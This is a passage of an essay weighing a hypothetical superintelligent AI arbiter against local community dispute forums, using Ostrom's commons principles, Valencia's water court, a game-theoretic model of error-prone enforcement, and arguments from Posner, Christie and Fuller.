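# Superintelligent Arbitration or Local Forums for Settling Community Disputes

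## Ostrom's rule on disputes and what a superintelligent arbiter would change

A commons is a resource that many people use and can exhaust, such as an irrigation canal, a pasture or a fishery. Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying why some communities look after such resources for centuries while others ruin them. Part of her answer was that the communities that last tend to have a nearby forum where members can settle disputes quickly and at low cost. If an artificial intelligence could one day decide disputes faster, more cheaply and more accurately than any person, a community might hand its disputes over to it. Whether it should depends on what the local forum does for its members.

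### Where the design principles come from

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) sorted goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and by how much one person's use leaves for others. A weather forecast is hard to keep from anyone, and one person hearing it leaves just as much for everyone else. A baker can easily refuse to hand over a loaf of bread, and the loaf is gone once someone eats it. Canal water is hard to keep from farmers because it runs past all their fields, but the supply is limited. Each farmer gains by taking a little extra, and if they all do, the canal runs dry. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people in this position could not escape it by themselves and that somebody outside had to impose a solution. Much of the policy advice of the time offered a choice between government control and private ownership.

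In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) looked for resource users who had escaped the tragedy of the commons by themselves. She drew on other researchers' fieldwork in Swiss and Japanese mountain villages, the irrigated plains of eastern Spain and irrigation communities in the Philippines, all places where the users' own institutions had survived for generations. She compared these with fisheries, groundwater basins and irrigation projects whose institutions were fragile or had failed.

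Ostrom first looked for specific rules that the survivors shared. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalled spending weeks reading cases and redoing statistics without finding any, because the rules varied too much. A Japanese village gave rights to households, for example, while in eastern Spain a farmer's right to water usually came with the land. So she looked instead for broader kinds of arrangement that the survivors had in common. She found eight, which she called design principles, though she did not assume the farmers and fishers had them in mind. In 1990 she described the list as quite speculative and would not yet call the principles necessary conditions for success. In 2009 she reported a review in which 24 of 33 later studies moderately or strongly supported them as a set.

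The sixth principle concerns disputes. Appropriators (Ostrom's word for the people who draw on the resource; her later versions have "users") and their officials "have rapid access to low-cost local arenas to resolve conflicts", whether between appropriators or with officials. This principle depends on several of the others. Users can take part in changing the rules. The people who watch for breaches are users themselves or answer to them, and a guard who reports a breach needs somewhere to take the report. Penalties depend on how serious the offence was and on its circumstances, so somebody has to establish what the circumstances were. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to run their own institutions. If any loser could get the state to overturn the result, the forum would not settle much.

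Ostrom included the principle because people interpret even simple rules differently, and because someone who makes an honest mistake needs an acceptable way to make up for it. She acknowledged that having a forum does not guarantee that an institution will last, but she found it hard to imagine a complex set of rules lasting without one. Some of the forums in her cases were very informal, and the community's leaders also served as its judges.

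Disputes need to be settled quickly because delay can ruin crops, and cheaply because the sums at stake are often small. The Raymond Basin, a body of groundwater near Los Angeles that Ostrom also described, shows how slow and expensive a court case can be. The city of Pasadena sued the other pumpers in 1937, and the court asked a state agency to work out how much water the basin could safely yield and how much the pumpers were taking. The agency's draft report arrived in March 1943 and cost about $53,000. It put the safe yield at 21,900 acre-feet a year and actual pumping at 29,400. Once the parties had authoritative figures, all but two of the 32 signed a settlement within six months of serious bargaining, and the judge based his final judgment of December 1944 on it. Fact-finding therefore caused much of the delay, and a very capable AI might reduce the time it takes to almost nothing.

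The clause about officials matters because officials make mistakes too. Ostrom retells a story that the political scientist Margaret McKean collected in the Japanese village of Hirano. A guard patrolling a closed mountain commons found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable trellises. They thought the village headman had set the opening date too late to save their crops. They had formally broken a rule, but their real dispute was with the headman's decision. The village had them donate to the school as a fine.

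### Valencia's water court

Valencia's water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, illustrates what Ostrom meant by "local". It handles disputes over canals that carry water from the river Turia to the farmland around the city. Ostrom counted seven canals under the court, while the court's own leaflet, Tribunal de las Aguas (2026), lists eight. The farmers on each canal elect a chief executive, the syndic, who must personally farm land there and have a reputation for honesty. The syndics are the judges, and they choose one of themselves as president, as Perilla Granados and Meza Prada explain in *El Tribunal de las Aguas de la Vega de Valencia* (2026). The court's *News* page records the first woman syndic, Mireia Sanmartín, in October 2025.

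The court sits in public every Thursday at noon outside the Apostles' Door of the cathedral. A case usually starts with a canal guard, who makes sure water reaches each farm in its turn. Before any hearing, the canal's syndic investigates, inspecting the site and questioning witnesses if necessary. Fairén Guillén, a professor of procedural law who studied the court for twenty-five years, writes in *The Oral and Efficient Process before the Thousand-Year-Old the Valencian Water Tribunal* that the syndic can close the case at this stage if the offender pays for the damage on the spot, or if the parties have agreed and the community's general interest has not suffered.

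Otherwise the guard summons the accused for the following Thursday. The Tribunal de las Aguas' *Operation* describes an oral hearing in Valencian, without lawyers or written documents. The guard or the complainant speaks, then the president asks what the accused has to say. The judges ask questions, hear witnesses and can inspect the canal themselves. The syndic of the litigants' own canal takes no part in the deliberation. If the accused comes from the right bank of the river, the syndics of the left bank propose the sentence, and vice versa. The judges confer in front of the crowd, but so quietly that Fairén Guillén, who often sat beside them, never heard a word. They give their verdict immediately, and nobody can appeal it. Fairén Guillén defends this with the maxim that the sun does not stand still, since the fruit would be useless by the time an appeal court had ruled.

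The Tribunal de las Aguas' *Key features* puts the court's cost close to zero. The judges receive no salary or allowance and the court charges no fees, though the accused pays the travel expenses of the guard or bailiff. A case can wait at most 21 days.

Each canal's ordinances fix the penalties. The court can add damages, or order someone to rebuild a broken channel or stop taking a neighbour's water, and the canal's syndic enforces its decisions. The size of today's fines is less clear than the size of past fines in Castellón, a nearby irrigated plain with a similar system, where the fine books for 1443 and 1486 survive. Ostrom, using the historian Thomas Glick's work on these books, reports 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, among roughly a thousand households. The authorised fines were high, but people actually paid a few pennies at most, and the amount varied with the gravity of the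 offence and probably with what the offender could afford. Ostrom thought this was sensible, because a harsh penalty for someone who normally keeps the rules and breaks them once in desperation mostly causes resentment.

The court rules on who may take water and when, and on damage to the system, but leaves questions of ownership to the ordinary courts. Its verdicts hold because Spanish law recognises it as a customary court. Peris Albentosa (2026), in *Guerres per aigua en la histórica valenciana*, counters the myth of a thousand years of harmony with a long record of disputes, riots and military interventions over scarce water in the region. Ostrom also described conflict there as always just beneath the surface.

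### A stuck gate in a drought

An invented case based on Valencia's rotation system can be used to compare ways of settling a dispute. When water is short, it passes down the canal from farm to farm in a fixed order. On his turn, a farmer opens his gate and takes what his crops need, so long as he wastes none. If his gate is shut when the water arrives, he misses his turn and waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the syndic gives priority to the crops in most need and decides how long each farmer may draw water.

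Suppose that during such a drought an upstream farmer's gate sticks just as the water reaches him. By the time he frees it, the water is running to the neighbour below. He opens the gate anyway and takes what he thinks he was due. The neighbour is left short and loses part of a crop.

He clearly took water out of turn, but almost everything else is open to argument. The gate may have stuck, or he may have arrived late and be using the gate as an excuse. Someone may have been responsible for maintaining it. The drought would have killed some of the neighbour's crop anyway. If the upstream field was drier, the syndic might have let him go first had he asked. Whatever the answer, both men will draw on the same canal in the next rotation.

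### Who the third party is and what it does

In adjudication, a third party settles a dispute with a binding decision. Arbitration is adjudication by someone the parties have agreed on. A mediator helps the parties work towards a settlement but cannot impose one.

Valencia's court adjudicates disputes rather than mediating them. It doesn't need the upstream farmer's consent to hear a case against him, and if he ignores three summonses, the judges can convict him in his absence. Ostrom's principle requires an arena for disputes but doesn't specify whether the people in it should rule or persuade, although people who praise community justice often have a mediator in mind.

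Many forums do both. In El Español's *La justicia del agua, en peligro* (2026), the court's president, Enrique Aguilar Valls, says the syndics try to mediate between farmers so that disputes never reach the Thursday hearing. Further south, Murcia's water court, the Council of Good Men, inspects the site and tries to reconcile the parties before it holds a trial. In neighbouring Orihuela, according to Ostrom, a single magistrate sentences anyone who confesses and otherwise tries to get the parties to agree on terms he can accept.

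An AI could also do either job, which gives four possibilities for the stuck gate:

| Third party | Decides | Mediates |
|---|---|---|
| Local human | The syndics convict the upstream farmer and order him to pay for the lost crop | The canal's syndic talks to both men, and the upstream farmer agrees to give up part of his next turn |
| AI | The AI examines the gate, the flow of water and the crop, then issues a binding ruling | The AI hears both men and suggests terms, which either of them can refuse |

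Many comparisons between machines and village justice vary both who handles the dispute and how. They set a human who reconciles people against an AI that hands down rulings, which are diagonally opposite cells in this table, and then credit the difference to the human. If the farmers get on better after a talk with their syndic than after a ruling from a machine, the talking may be what helped, and an AI mediator might have done as well. Similarly, an AI mediator that leaves people more content than a court does may owe its success to mediation, in which case a human mediator is the fair comparison.

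The table's human row also includes only local people, so it leaves out the difference between them and professional judges. Much evidence about human judges concerns professionals in state courts who have never seen the canal. Showing that a machine outperforms such a judge does not show that it would outperform a neighbour.

### What the arbiter would change

The superintelligent arbiter is a hypothetical AI that decides disputes far better than any human on facts, law and prediction, at almost no cost. It belongs in the table's lower left box. The name "arbiter" is slightly loose, since strictly speaking the parties would have to agree to it first. The working assumption is that it gets the facts right and aims for a result that is fair to the parties. That is a lot to assume, and the assumption comes into question later, but it means that any objection to the arbiter that survives must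 be about something other than error or malice.

A superintelligent arbiter would probably settle disputes faster and more cheaply than a village forum, even though somebody would have to supply it with measurements. Valencia's weekly sitting is very fast for a court, but the arbiter could rule on the stuck gate the same afternoon, before the next farmer's turn. The syndics are unpaid, but the sittings still take up their Thursdays. On a canal without sensors, a person might still need to walk out and look at the gate, as the syndics do now.

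The remaining term, "local", covers several things that happen to come together in Valencia. The court is easy to reach, and its judges know the ground and the ordinances. They also make their living from the water they rule on. The farmers on their own canals can vote them out, and any judge can be accused before the same court.

Most farmers could reach an AI by telephone more easily than they could get to the cathedral door. With the ordinances, the flow records and a good model of how crops fail, it could plausibly know more about the stuck gate than anyone on the canal. But it could not depend on the canal for a living or be tried for stealing water from it. Whether the farmers could dismiss it would depend on who ran it.

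People could reasonably disagree about how much of this the sixth principle requires. A supporter of the arbiter might say that farmers judged farmers because nobody else knew enough or could come quickly enough, so "local" was only a means to speed, low cost and knowledge. The court's procedure gives this view some support. In the stuck-gate case, the one judge the two men had a vote in choosing must stay out of the deliberation, evidently because the Valencians regard that much closeness as a danger. But El Español reports that the water courts also help farmers to know the rules, accept them and take part in changing them, in addition to punishing offenders. If that is right, the farmers who come to the cathedral door to argue and watch do part of the court's work, and a correct ruling on a telephone would not replace it.

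## The case for a superintelligent arbiter

One argument for AI arbitration is that people now forgo useful agreements because enforcing them is too expensive. Two farmers in a place without a water court might both gain from swapping turns, but if one cheated, suing him would cost more than the water is worth, so they don't swap. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a 2026 article by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes "arbitrarily easy arbitration", in which AI adjudicators would be so cheap, quick and reliably neutral that people would risk many more deals.

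### Forethought's sketch

The parties to a contract would opt in to a standard clause that sends any dispute to an AI. The AI reads the contract at the start, asks the parties to confirm that it has understood the terms, and can warn them about unclear ones. If a dispute arises, the AI gathers documents, transaction logs and messages, interviews each side and takes further evidence. It assesses the case from several standpoints (legal precedent, commonsense morality, each party's own view) and simulates a debate between them where they conflict. It then decides what is fairest overall and explains its reasons in detail. If the parties have put money in escrow, the AI can release it automatically.

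On the Valencian canal, the AI would apply the ordinances instead of the contract. The upstream farmer would tell the AI about his stuck gate, the neighbour would send pictures of his crop, and the AI would check both accounts against the flow records. It might rule that the upstream farmer owes half the loss, and add that he would have owed nothing if he had called the syndic before opening the gate.

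Forethought proposes several safeguards so that people don't have to take the AI's neutrality on trust. Auditors would check a sample of its rulings. A public database of precedents would help people see, before they sign up, how disputes like theirs usually end. The loser could pay a small fee to submit more evidence and have an automated system review the case in more depth, or a larger fee to bring in human auditors. They could go to court as a last resort. Forethought also suggests a trial period in which the AI and human arbitrators decide the same real cases, but only the humans' decisions count.

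These checks would probably catch an arbiter that was often wrong, but they don't settle who is accountable for a bad ruling. A human judge's legitimacy depends on an established system of accountability, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the problem of reproducing such a system for AI agents that act independently.

In 2026 Forethought thought that AI systems' judgement might not be good enough for high stakes, that they couldn't handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events, and that nobody could verify their neutrality to the standard that the full version needs. A superintelligent arbiter would by definition have overcome the first two problems, but not necessarily the third. Even if it were perfectly fair, the farmers might have no way of knowing it. They would also need either courts that recognised its rulings or a contract that enforced itself.

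Forethought's fears are about coordination technology in general, and arbitration is only one of the six kinds it describes. Tools that help people cooperate also help companies collude against the public and small groups plot coups. Some of the tools, including arbitration, could use a lot of computing power, so wealthy people and firms may benefit first. The fear most relevant to a canal is that people will become more selfish as automated systems replace social ones that encourage good behaviour. A farmer who waits his turn because his neighbours would remember if he didn't may be less patient once the only consequence of taking water out of turn is a bill. Forethought still favours careful development, partly because it expects someone to build these tools eventually.

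The series overview, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), groups arbitration with tools that help people trust outside processes more and so make deals they can't make now. That is most useful to strangers doing business. Farmers who share a canal already have to deal with each other, so they would gain mainly from better and cheaper rulings.

### Judging an arbiter by its rulings

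The American law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that if a program diagnoses illnesses reliably, people should use it whether or not they want to call it intelligent. He would treat judges the same way. Some farmers would object that a machine can't really judge, however good its rulings look, but Volokh thinks this is the wrong thing to care about.

In his test, a program and, say, ten average human judges work through the same ten cases, and a panel of experts marks the results without knowing which are the program's. He names it after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who out-hammered a steam drill and died of the effort. The railway couldn't hire a crew of John Henrys, so the drill only had to beat an ordinary worker. Similarly, an AI judge only has to match the average of the people it would replace. For the US Supreme Court that means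 experienced appeal judges, and for Valencia it would mean the syndics.

On questions of law, Volokh would have the experts mark each opinion by whether it persuades them to agree with the result, not just admire the craft. If the AI keeps convincing them, he sees no sensible ground for calling it a bad judge. He would introduce it in stages. It would first draft opinions for human judges, and once they hardly ever changed a draft, it could decide cases alone, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's every brief when it makes her a partner. Businesses could try it early in arbitration, since both sides can consent.

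Volokh suggests that the panel can mark decisions for compassion too. If the AI's decisions score highest, litigants will get compassionate judgments from something that may feel no compassion. To check for prejudice, testers can give an AI the same case twice, changing only a witness's race or sex and clearing its memory in between, which they can't do with a human judge. Opposing groups can also agree beforehand on test cases and acceptable answers. Upstream and downstream farmers, for example, could use thirty old disputes from their canal and reject any arbiter that favoured either group.

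This test is a good way to compare two sets of legal opinions, but it helps less with a dispute over a stuck gate. Volokh wants a different test for findings of fact, and the two farmers disagree mostly about facts. A well-written account of how the gate jammed can persuade a panel and still be false. A superintelligent arbiter would presumably argue better than anyone on the panel, so its persuasiveness would be weak evidence of its accuracy. Testers would need cases where they already know what happened, perhaps because a camera recorded the gate.

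*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a stricter check on legal reasoning because, it argues, law needs provable guarantees as well as high accuracy. A language model would propose an analysis, and a formal verifier, a program that tests each step against a rigorous standard, would reject whatever fails. The paper presents this as the most plausible path to "legal superintelligence". In the canal dispute, a verifier could confirm that the ordinances require a fine from anyone who draws water out of turn, but it couldn't confirm that the gate stuck.

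People could also disagree about what counts as the result. Volokh's panel reads opinions, so if the Thursday hearing also teaches the ordinances to the farmers who watch it, the panel won't see that. Someone could keep Volokh's principle and widen the test, for example by comparing how many rules were broken and crops lost on two canals after five years. But then the principle favours neither the AI nor the syndics until somebody has made the comparison.

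### Adding up running costs and errors

An economist would want to know how much better the rulings are and what they cost. In *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, Richard Posner (1973) treated the purpose of legal procedure as minimising the sum of two costs. Direct costs are the costs of running the process, such as the time of judges, lawyers and litigants. Error costs are the harm that wrong decisions do, which he estimated by multiplying the probability of an error by the harm if one occurs. On this view, it makes no sense to spend another dollar on a hearing to prevent 99 cents' worth of error.

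Some invented figures show how strongly this can favour an arbiter:

| Per dispute | Local forum | Superintelligent arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | 50 | 1 |
| Chance of an error | 20% | 2% |
| Harm from an error | 400 | 400 |
| Expected error cost | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 130 | 9 |

The arbiter saves 121 per dispute, 49 in running costs and 72 in losses from errors. The forum is worth keeping only if it produces more than 121 of value per dispute beyond the verdict itself, for instance by getting the farmers back on speaking terms or improving the ordinances.

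The extra value a forum must provide depends heavily on the assumed figures. A forum nearly as cheap as Valencia's might cost 5 per dispute. If it erred 5% of the time, its total would be 25, and it would need only a little over 16 of extra value. If a few powerful families controlled a forum and it got 40% of cases wrong, its total at the original running cost would be 210, and it would need 201 of extra value. The arbiter's 2% error rate is also a guess, which tests of existing AI judges can help assess.

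A court's error can harm people who never go to court. Posner described a company that could prevent some of the accidents it causes by buying safety equipment. If the courts fail to hold it liable in a fifth of the cases where they should, it has less reason to buy the equipment, and potential victims have more reason to spend money protecting themselves. On the canal, an upstream farmer who expected to escape liability one time in five would take less care over his gate, and his neighbour might build a storage tank that he wouldn't otherwise need.

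Posner thought the rule could also serve aims other than economic efficiency, provided somebody could put a price on failing to achieve them. He admitted that his article did "scant justice" to the part courts play in making law. So a supporter of local forums can use the same calculation and count repaired friendships and better rules in the forums' favor. In practice, hours and wrong verdicts are much easier to price than friendships, and people may leave out whatever they can't price.

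A supporter of the arbiter could reasonably reply that the community could let the AI decide the cases and spend some of the 121 on the other things directly. The farmers could still meet on Thursdays to talk about the canal, without judging each other. It isn't obvious that many would come to a meeting where nothing was at stake, but the forum's defenders need to explain why these benefits have to come from judging disputes.

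### Ostrom's herders and the mistaken fine

Wrong verdicts also damage a commons, because people who expect them may stop keeping the rules. Ostrom showed this with a game in which two herders share a meadow that can feed a limited number of animals. An honest herder grazes half that number, and a cheat grazes as many as he can sell at a profit. If both are honest, they make 10 each. If only one cheats, he makes 11 and the honest one loses 1. If both cheat, they make nothing. Whatever the other does, each makes 1 more by cheating, so both cheat and end up with nothing instead of 10 each. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

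Now suppose an outside authority fines cheats 2. If it never makes a mistake, cheating on an honest partner pays 9 and honesty pays 10, so the herders stay honest. Ostrom then let the authority make mistakes. It fines a cheat with probability *y* and an honest herder with probability *x*. With an honest partner, honesty pays 10 − 2*x* on average and cheating pays 11 − 2*y*. Honesty therefore pays better only if

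*y* − *x* > 0.5.

The condition is the same if the partner cheats, since honesty then pays −1 − 2*x* and cheating pays −2*y*. If the authority is equally likely to go wrong with honest herders and with cheats, it has to be right more than 75% of the time. Compare one that is right 70% of the time with one that is right 98% of the time:

| Average payoff | *x* = 0.3, *y* = 0.7 | *x* = 0.02, *y* = 0.98 |
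|---|---|---|
| Each herder, both honest | 9.4 | 9.96 |
| Cheat with an honest partner | 9.6 | 9.04 |
| Honest herder with a cheating partner | −1.6 | −1.04 |
| Each herder, both cheating | −1.4 | −1.96 |

Under the 70% authority, both herders cheat and lose 1.4 each, which is worse than having no authority. (Ostrom's text puts this loss at 1.6, but her formula and diagram both give 1.4.) Under the 98% authority, both stay honest and earn 9.96 each.

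Ostrom meant this as a warning about central governments. She believed officials make such errors more often than policy writers assumed, because they lack detailed local knowledge. She also repeated another scholar's point that it is inconsistent to assume herders are short-sighted and selfish while their ruler is wise and public-spirited. A superintelligent arbiter might have the knowledge those officials lacked. Her argument about errors would then favor using the arbiter, but the objection about the ruler's motives would still apply to it.

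The gain is smaller if the existing forum is good enough. The forum in the worked example errs 20% of the time. If it misjudges cheats and honest herders equally often, it keeps the herders honest and leaves them with 9.6 each, so an arbiter with 98% accuracy would add only 0.36. But a more accurate arbiter can keep fines low. The authority with 70% accuracy could also make honesty the better choice by raising the fine above 2.5, but each honest herder would then lose at least 0.75 on average in mistaken fines. With 98% accuracy, a fine of 1.05 is enough. This gives some reason to think an AI could make light fines, which Ostrom admired in Castellón, work in more places.

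However, *y* is the chance that a cheat is penalized, so it depends on somebody noticing the extra animals. Suppose an arbiter judges every case correctly but hears about only half of the cheating. Then *x* is 0 and *y* is 0.5, and honesty still earns a herder no more than cheating. The arbiter would need sensors in the meadow, or herders willing to report each other.

Some experimental evidence suggests that unreliable punishment damages cooperation. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2021) had 320 people play an online game in groups of four. Each round, players received 10 units and chose how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Players could then pay to fine each other. In the control groups, each unit spent on a fine took exactly 3 units from the target. In the noisiest groups, it took a random amount between 0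 and 6, which still averaged 3. Players earned an average of 10.1 units a round in the control groups and 5.6 in the noisiest groups. The share who contributed 8 units or more was 62% in the control groups and 31% in the noisiest groups. Players in the noisiest groups also spent more on fining people who had contributed more than they had, 0.93 units compared with 0.42 in the control groups.

The experiment supports Ostrom's arithmetic only indirectly, because the players imposed the fines themselves and only the size of the fines was random, so no authority convicted anyone by mistake. Reliable punishment also didn't do very well, since the control groups earned roughly the 10 units each that they would have earned by contributing nothing and fining nobody.

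### Herders who hire their own enforcer

Ostrom's alternative was to let the herders make a contract. Before they put any animals on the meadow, they negotiate how to share it and how to pay someone to enforce the agreement. The contract binds them only if both agree, so either can veto an unequal split. They end up sharing the meadow and the enforcer's fee equally. Each makes 10 minus his half of the fee, so the deal is worth making as long as that half is below 10. If they can't agree, at worst they both go back to cheating and make nothing, whereas the 70% authority left them with a loss.

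The enforcer could be a private arbitrator, like those businesses often use to avoid the civil courts. Ostrom also pointed to professional sports leagues, which employ their own people to watch for cheating during games. Such an arbitrator settles disputes under rules the parties have already accepted and doesn't impose an agreement on them. The herders use the same meadow every year, so they have a fairly good idea of how many animals it can feed, and they can see what the others are doing. Since the contract is their own, they also have a reason to report anyone who breaks it. A government agency, by contrast, has to hire inspectors and make sure they do their job.

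An AI could take the enforcer's place in this game. The herders would write the rules, choose the AI and report breaches to it. If the AI cost almost nothing, each herder would keep nearly all of his 10. This arrangement is close to the opt-in clause in Forethought's sketch, and it is more attractive than an AI that a government puts in charge of the meadow. The herders' reports would also help the AI detect cheating it would otherwise miss.

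Ostrom's comparison is a little unfair to the outside authority, though, because she let the authority make mistakes but assumed that the hired enforcer never fails. If the herders hired someone who was right 70% of the time and set the fine at 2, they would have the same reason to cheat as before, at least until they fired him. She acknowledged that real contracts can go wrong because the herders misjudge the meadow, their monitoring breaks down or the enforcer doesn't keep his promise. A highly accurate AI hired as the enforcer would come closer to the one she assumed.

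A low price doesn't guarantee that people will use an arbiter. Ostrom cites a three-player model by Okada and Kliemt in which any two players, or all three, can make a contract that an outsider will enforce for free. They concluded that three players wouldn't use the free enforcer, although two might. An AI arbiter that charged nothing could still fail on a meadow shared by three herders if the rules for joining the contract were wrong.

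The herders also need a choice of enforcers. Ostrom expected arbitrators who compete for work to have a strong motive to be fair, but thought that one without competitors would be no easier to trust than a public agency with a monopoly. An AI that was far better than its rivals might soon have no competitors, and several services that ran on the same model could have the same faults. If the arbiter became unfair or expensive, a village that had kept its own forum could return to it, but one that had closed its forum years earlier would have to accept the arbiter's terms or go back to a meadow where everybody cheats.

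## The case for leaving disputes with the people who share them

The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie thought conflicts were valuable, both to the people in them and to their neighbours, and that industrial societies had too few. Posner, by contrast, counted a dispute as a cost, so on his accounting the best forum is the one that settles it most cheaply and accurately. Christie made his argument in a 1976 lecture at Sheffield, published the next year as *Conflicts as Property*. He objected that lawyers and other professionals take conflicts away from the people they belong to.

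### Who owns a conflict

Christie's example of a good hearing came from a village in Tanzania. A man and a woman who had ended their engagement were arguing over property. They sat in the middle of the room with relatives and friends close by, and the other villagers joined in with questions, information and jokes. The judges did very little, since everyone else knew more about village affairs. In the Scandinavian courts Christie knew, representatives did most of the talking, and in a criminal case the state took the victim's place. He thought the victim lost twice, first to the offender and then by being denied any real part in the case.

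Lawyers learn which facts matter legally, so they leave out much of what the parties think is important. The victim can't find out what sort of person the offender is, and the offender can't explain himself to the one person whose forgiveness might matter to him. Everyone else loses a chance to discuss how wrong the act was and which excuses should count. Christie thought people clarified their norms through such discussions. He proposed neighbourhood courts run by laypeople, which would establish what had happened, then work out what the victim needed, and only then consider punishment. He saw specialisation as the main danger and wanted as few experts as possible.

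A superintelligent arbiter could take a conflict away from the parties more completely than any lawyer. A lawyer needs the client's story, and a judge has to listen to it. In a water dispute between two farmers, an arbiter with flow records and a camera on the stuck gate might not need to hear from either of them. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) defined adjudication by the chance it guarantees the parties to present proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who has to attend to them. A judge at a livestock show can be expert and impartial without owing the exhibitors a hearing. An arbiter that already knew everything the farmers could tell it would be more like the livestock judge than a court.

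In other ways, though, an AI might take less away from the people in a dispute than lawyers do. Farmers could speak to it for themselves, at any length, about things a court would rule irrelevant. But they would still miss out on having to say these things to each other in front of people who know them both. The AI could require such a hearing, but it wouldn't need one to reach a verdict.

The idea of property also creates a problem for Christie's argument, because owners can give up what they own. If both farmers would rather have a ruling by telephone, nobody has stolen their conflict. Christie could answer that the other farmers have a share in it, since they learn from it. But then the two men would also deprive their neighbours by settling the matter privately over a drink, and few people would want to stop them.

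Removing the judge doesn't guarantee that the parties regain control of their conflict. Christie's argument was one of the founding ideas of restorative justice, which brings offenders and victims together to discuss the harm and how to repair it. In *Are conflicts property?*, Wood and Suzuki (2020) argue that the restorative conferences most English-speaking countries now hold for criminal cases have many of the faults Christie found in courts.

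### Helping the parties make their own rules

In a 1971 essay on mediation, Fuller explained more precisely what the parties can do for themselves. Burns (1989), in *The Appropriateness of Mediation*, quotes the essay and tests it against a case of his own. A court usually applies existing norms, whereas Fuller thought mediation commonly created new ones. He saw its central quality as its capacity "to reorient the parties toward each other" by helping them see their relationship in a new, shared way, so that they leave with different attitudes as well as different obligations.

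Burns, a law professor who had spent years representing poor tenants, mediated between a Chicago landlord and her tenant, whom he calls Maureen and Julie. Julie had withheld $200 of her rent to pay for new floor covering. Maureen had phoned Julie at work and told her she had no power over anything in the apartment, and Julie couldn't answer back in an open office. Maureen arrived at the mediation with a notice ending the tenancy and began to cross-examine Julie. Burns interrupted her and asked how she saw the situation. It turned out that each woman felt the other had shown her no respect. When Burns spoke to Maureen alone, she cried and said she had gone into property because people shouldn't have to live in inhuman conditions.

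Julie and Maureen eventually agreed that Julie would repay $80 of the $200, with no late fees, and that her next two rent payments would be due after her mid-month pay cheque. She would have four days to decide whether to sign a new lease at $400 a month, up from $320. A clause in the old lease might have let Maureen claim about $2,000, but it played no part in the bargaining. In Burns's experience, tenants who fought in court had to be ready to move out even if they won, because neither side could stand the other afterwards. This is one mediation, described by the man who ran it, and he thought the women created new norms only to a limited extent. But it shows that the parties can want something, in this case respect, that neither has claimed in a form a court could award.

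Fuller would use mediation only where two parties depended on each other enough to want to cooperate, and where impersonal rules about particular acts were a poor way to organise their relationship, as in a marriage. Even where such rules worked well, a mediator could help the parties write or change them. But if the rule was clear and the only issue was whether someone had broken it, for example by driving through a red light, he thought regularly mediating such cases would leave people unsure where they stood.

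By these tests, much of the stuck-gate dispute belongs in front of a judge. The ordinances are clear about taking water out of turn, and whether the gate jammed is a question of fact. But the ordinances may not cover how a farmer whose gate jams should treat the farmer downstream. A mediator could help the two agree that next time the upstream farmer will phone before reopening the gate and, in the following round, give back as many minutes as he took.

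Such an agreement would bind only the two of them, and the other farmers might never hear of it. The law professor Owen Fiss, whose attack on settlement Burns discusses, wanted courts to interpret and enforce a society's public values, which they can't do when the parties settle privately. Julie's case could have produced a ruling on when tenants may deduct repairs from their rent. Christie and Fiss both wanted disputes to clarify norms, but Christie thought professionals prevented this, while Fiss relied on professional judges to do it. The Tanzanian hearing met both concerns because the parties did the talking and the village listened. People who value local forums for teaching everyone the rules should prefer Valencia's Thursday sitting to private mediation by the syndic, which has no audience.

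### Disputes with many centres

Some disputes don't suit a judge because every part of the answer depends on every other part. Fuller called these problems polycentric, or many-centred, and compared them to a spider web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. One of his examples was a collection of paintings that a Mrs Timken left to two museums "in equal shares". If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so nobody can say who should have the Cézanne until the others are settled. A lawyer for one of the museums told the judge that they were good friends and would work it out.

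Sharing out water in a drought is a similar problem. Ten farmers can take their turns in 3,628,800 different orders, and moving one farmer up changes how long others wait and which crops die. Fuller thought adjudication handled such problems badly because courts are slow and can't trace all the repercussions of a decision. He also thought that the court wouldn't know whom to hear, since each possible decision affects different people, and that the parties would have no clear issue to argue about.

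Human judges are slow and have poor foresight, but a superintelligent arbiter would presumably not have these limits. It could work out the effects of every order of turns, then ask each farmer about those that affected him. This would also largely solve the problem of whom to hear.

The lack of a clear issue is harder to overcome, because it comes from adjudication itself. A farmer can inform the arbiter that his beans are dying, but that doesn't show he has a right to go fourth rather than sixth. Suppose one order of turns would destroy 100 crates of vegetables, all on one farm, and another would destroy 120 crates spread evenly over ten farms. Even a more intelligent arbiter couldn't tell which order was better until somebody had decided how many more crates it was acceptable to lose for the sake of fairness between farms. An AI that chose between these orders would be managing the canal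 rather than judging a dispute.

Fuller saw two suitable ways to handle strongly polycentric problems, managerial direction and contract, so his argument supports a good manager as much as farmers who bargain among themselves. He also described a "watermaster" whose work partly resembled mediation because he consulted the people affected. Valencia's syndic does a similar job in a drought, and an AI might do it better if the farmers set its goals.

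Most disputes are also polycentric to some degree. Fuller imagined a court that finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. The line's other crossings may be no different, and building underpasses at all of them might kill more people in blasting accidents than it saved. Similarly, a ruling that the upstream farmer should have replaced his old gate could oblige every farmer with an old gate to do the same. Fuller thought courts could cope with this if they treated precedents as open to revision when new problems appeared. A superintelligent arbiter could foresee many of these problems before ruling, so in ordinary cases Fuller's limit gives the farmers only a weak reason not to bring it their disputes.

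### How ranchers settled cattle trespass

In *Of Coase and Cattle*, the American law professor Robert Ellickson (1986) studied neighbours in Shasta County, a rural part of northern California, who mostly settled disputes without a judge or mediator. Cattle there often wandered onto other people's land. Their owners were generally not liable for accidental trespass on unfenced land in "open range" areas, but in "closed range" areas they were liable even if they had been careful. Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, mostly in 1982, with landowners, officials, lawyers, insurance adjusters and others, and searched court records for lawsuits.

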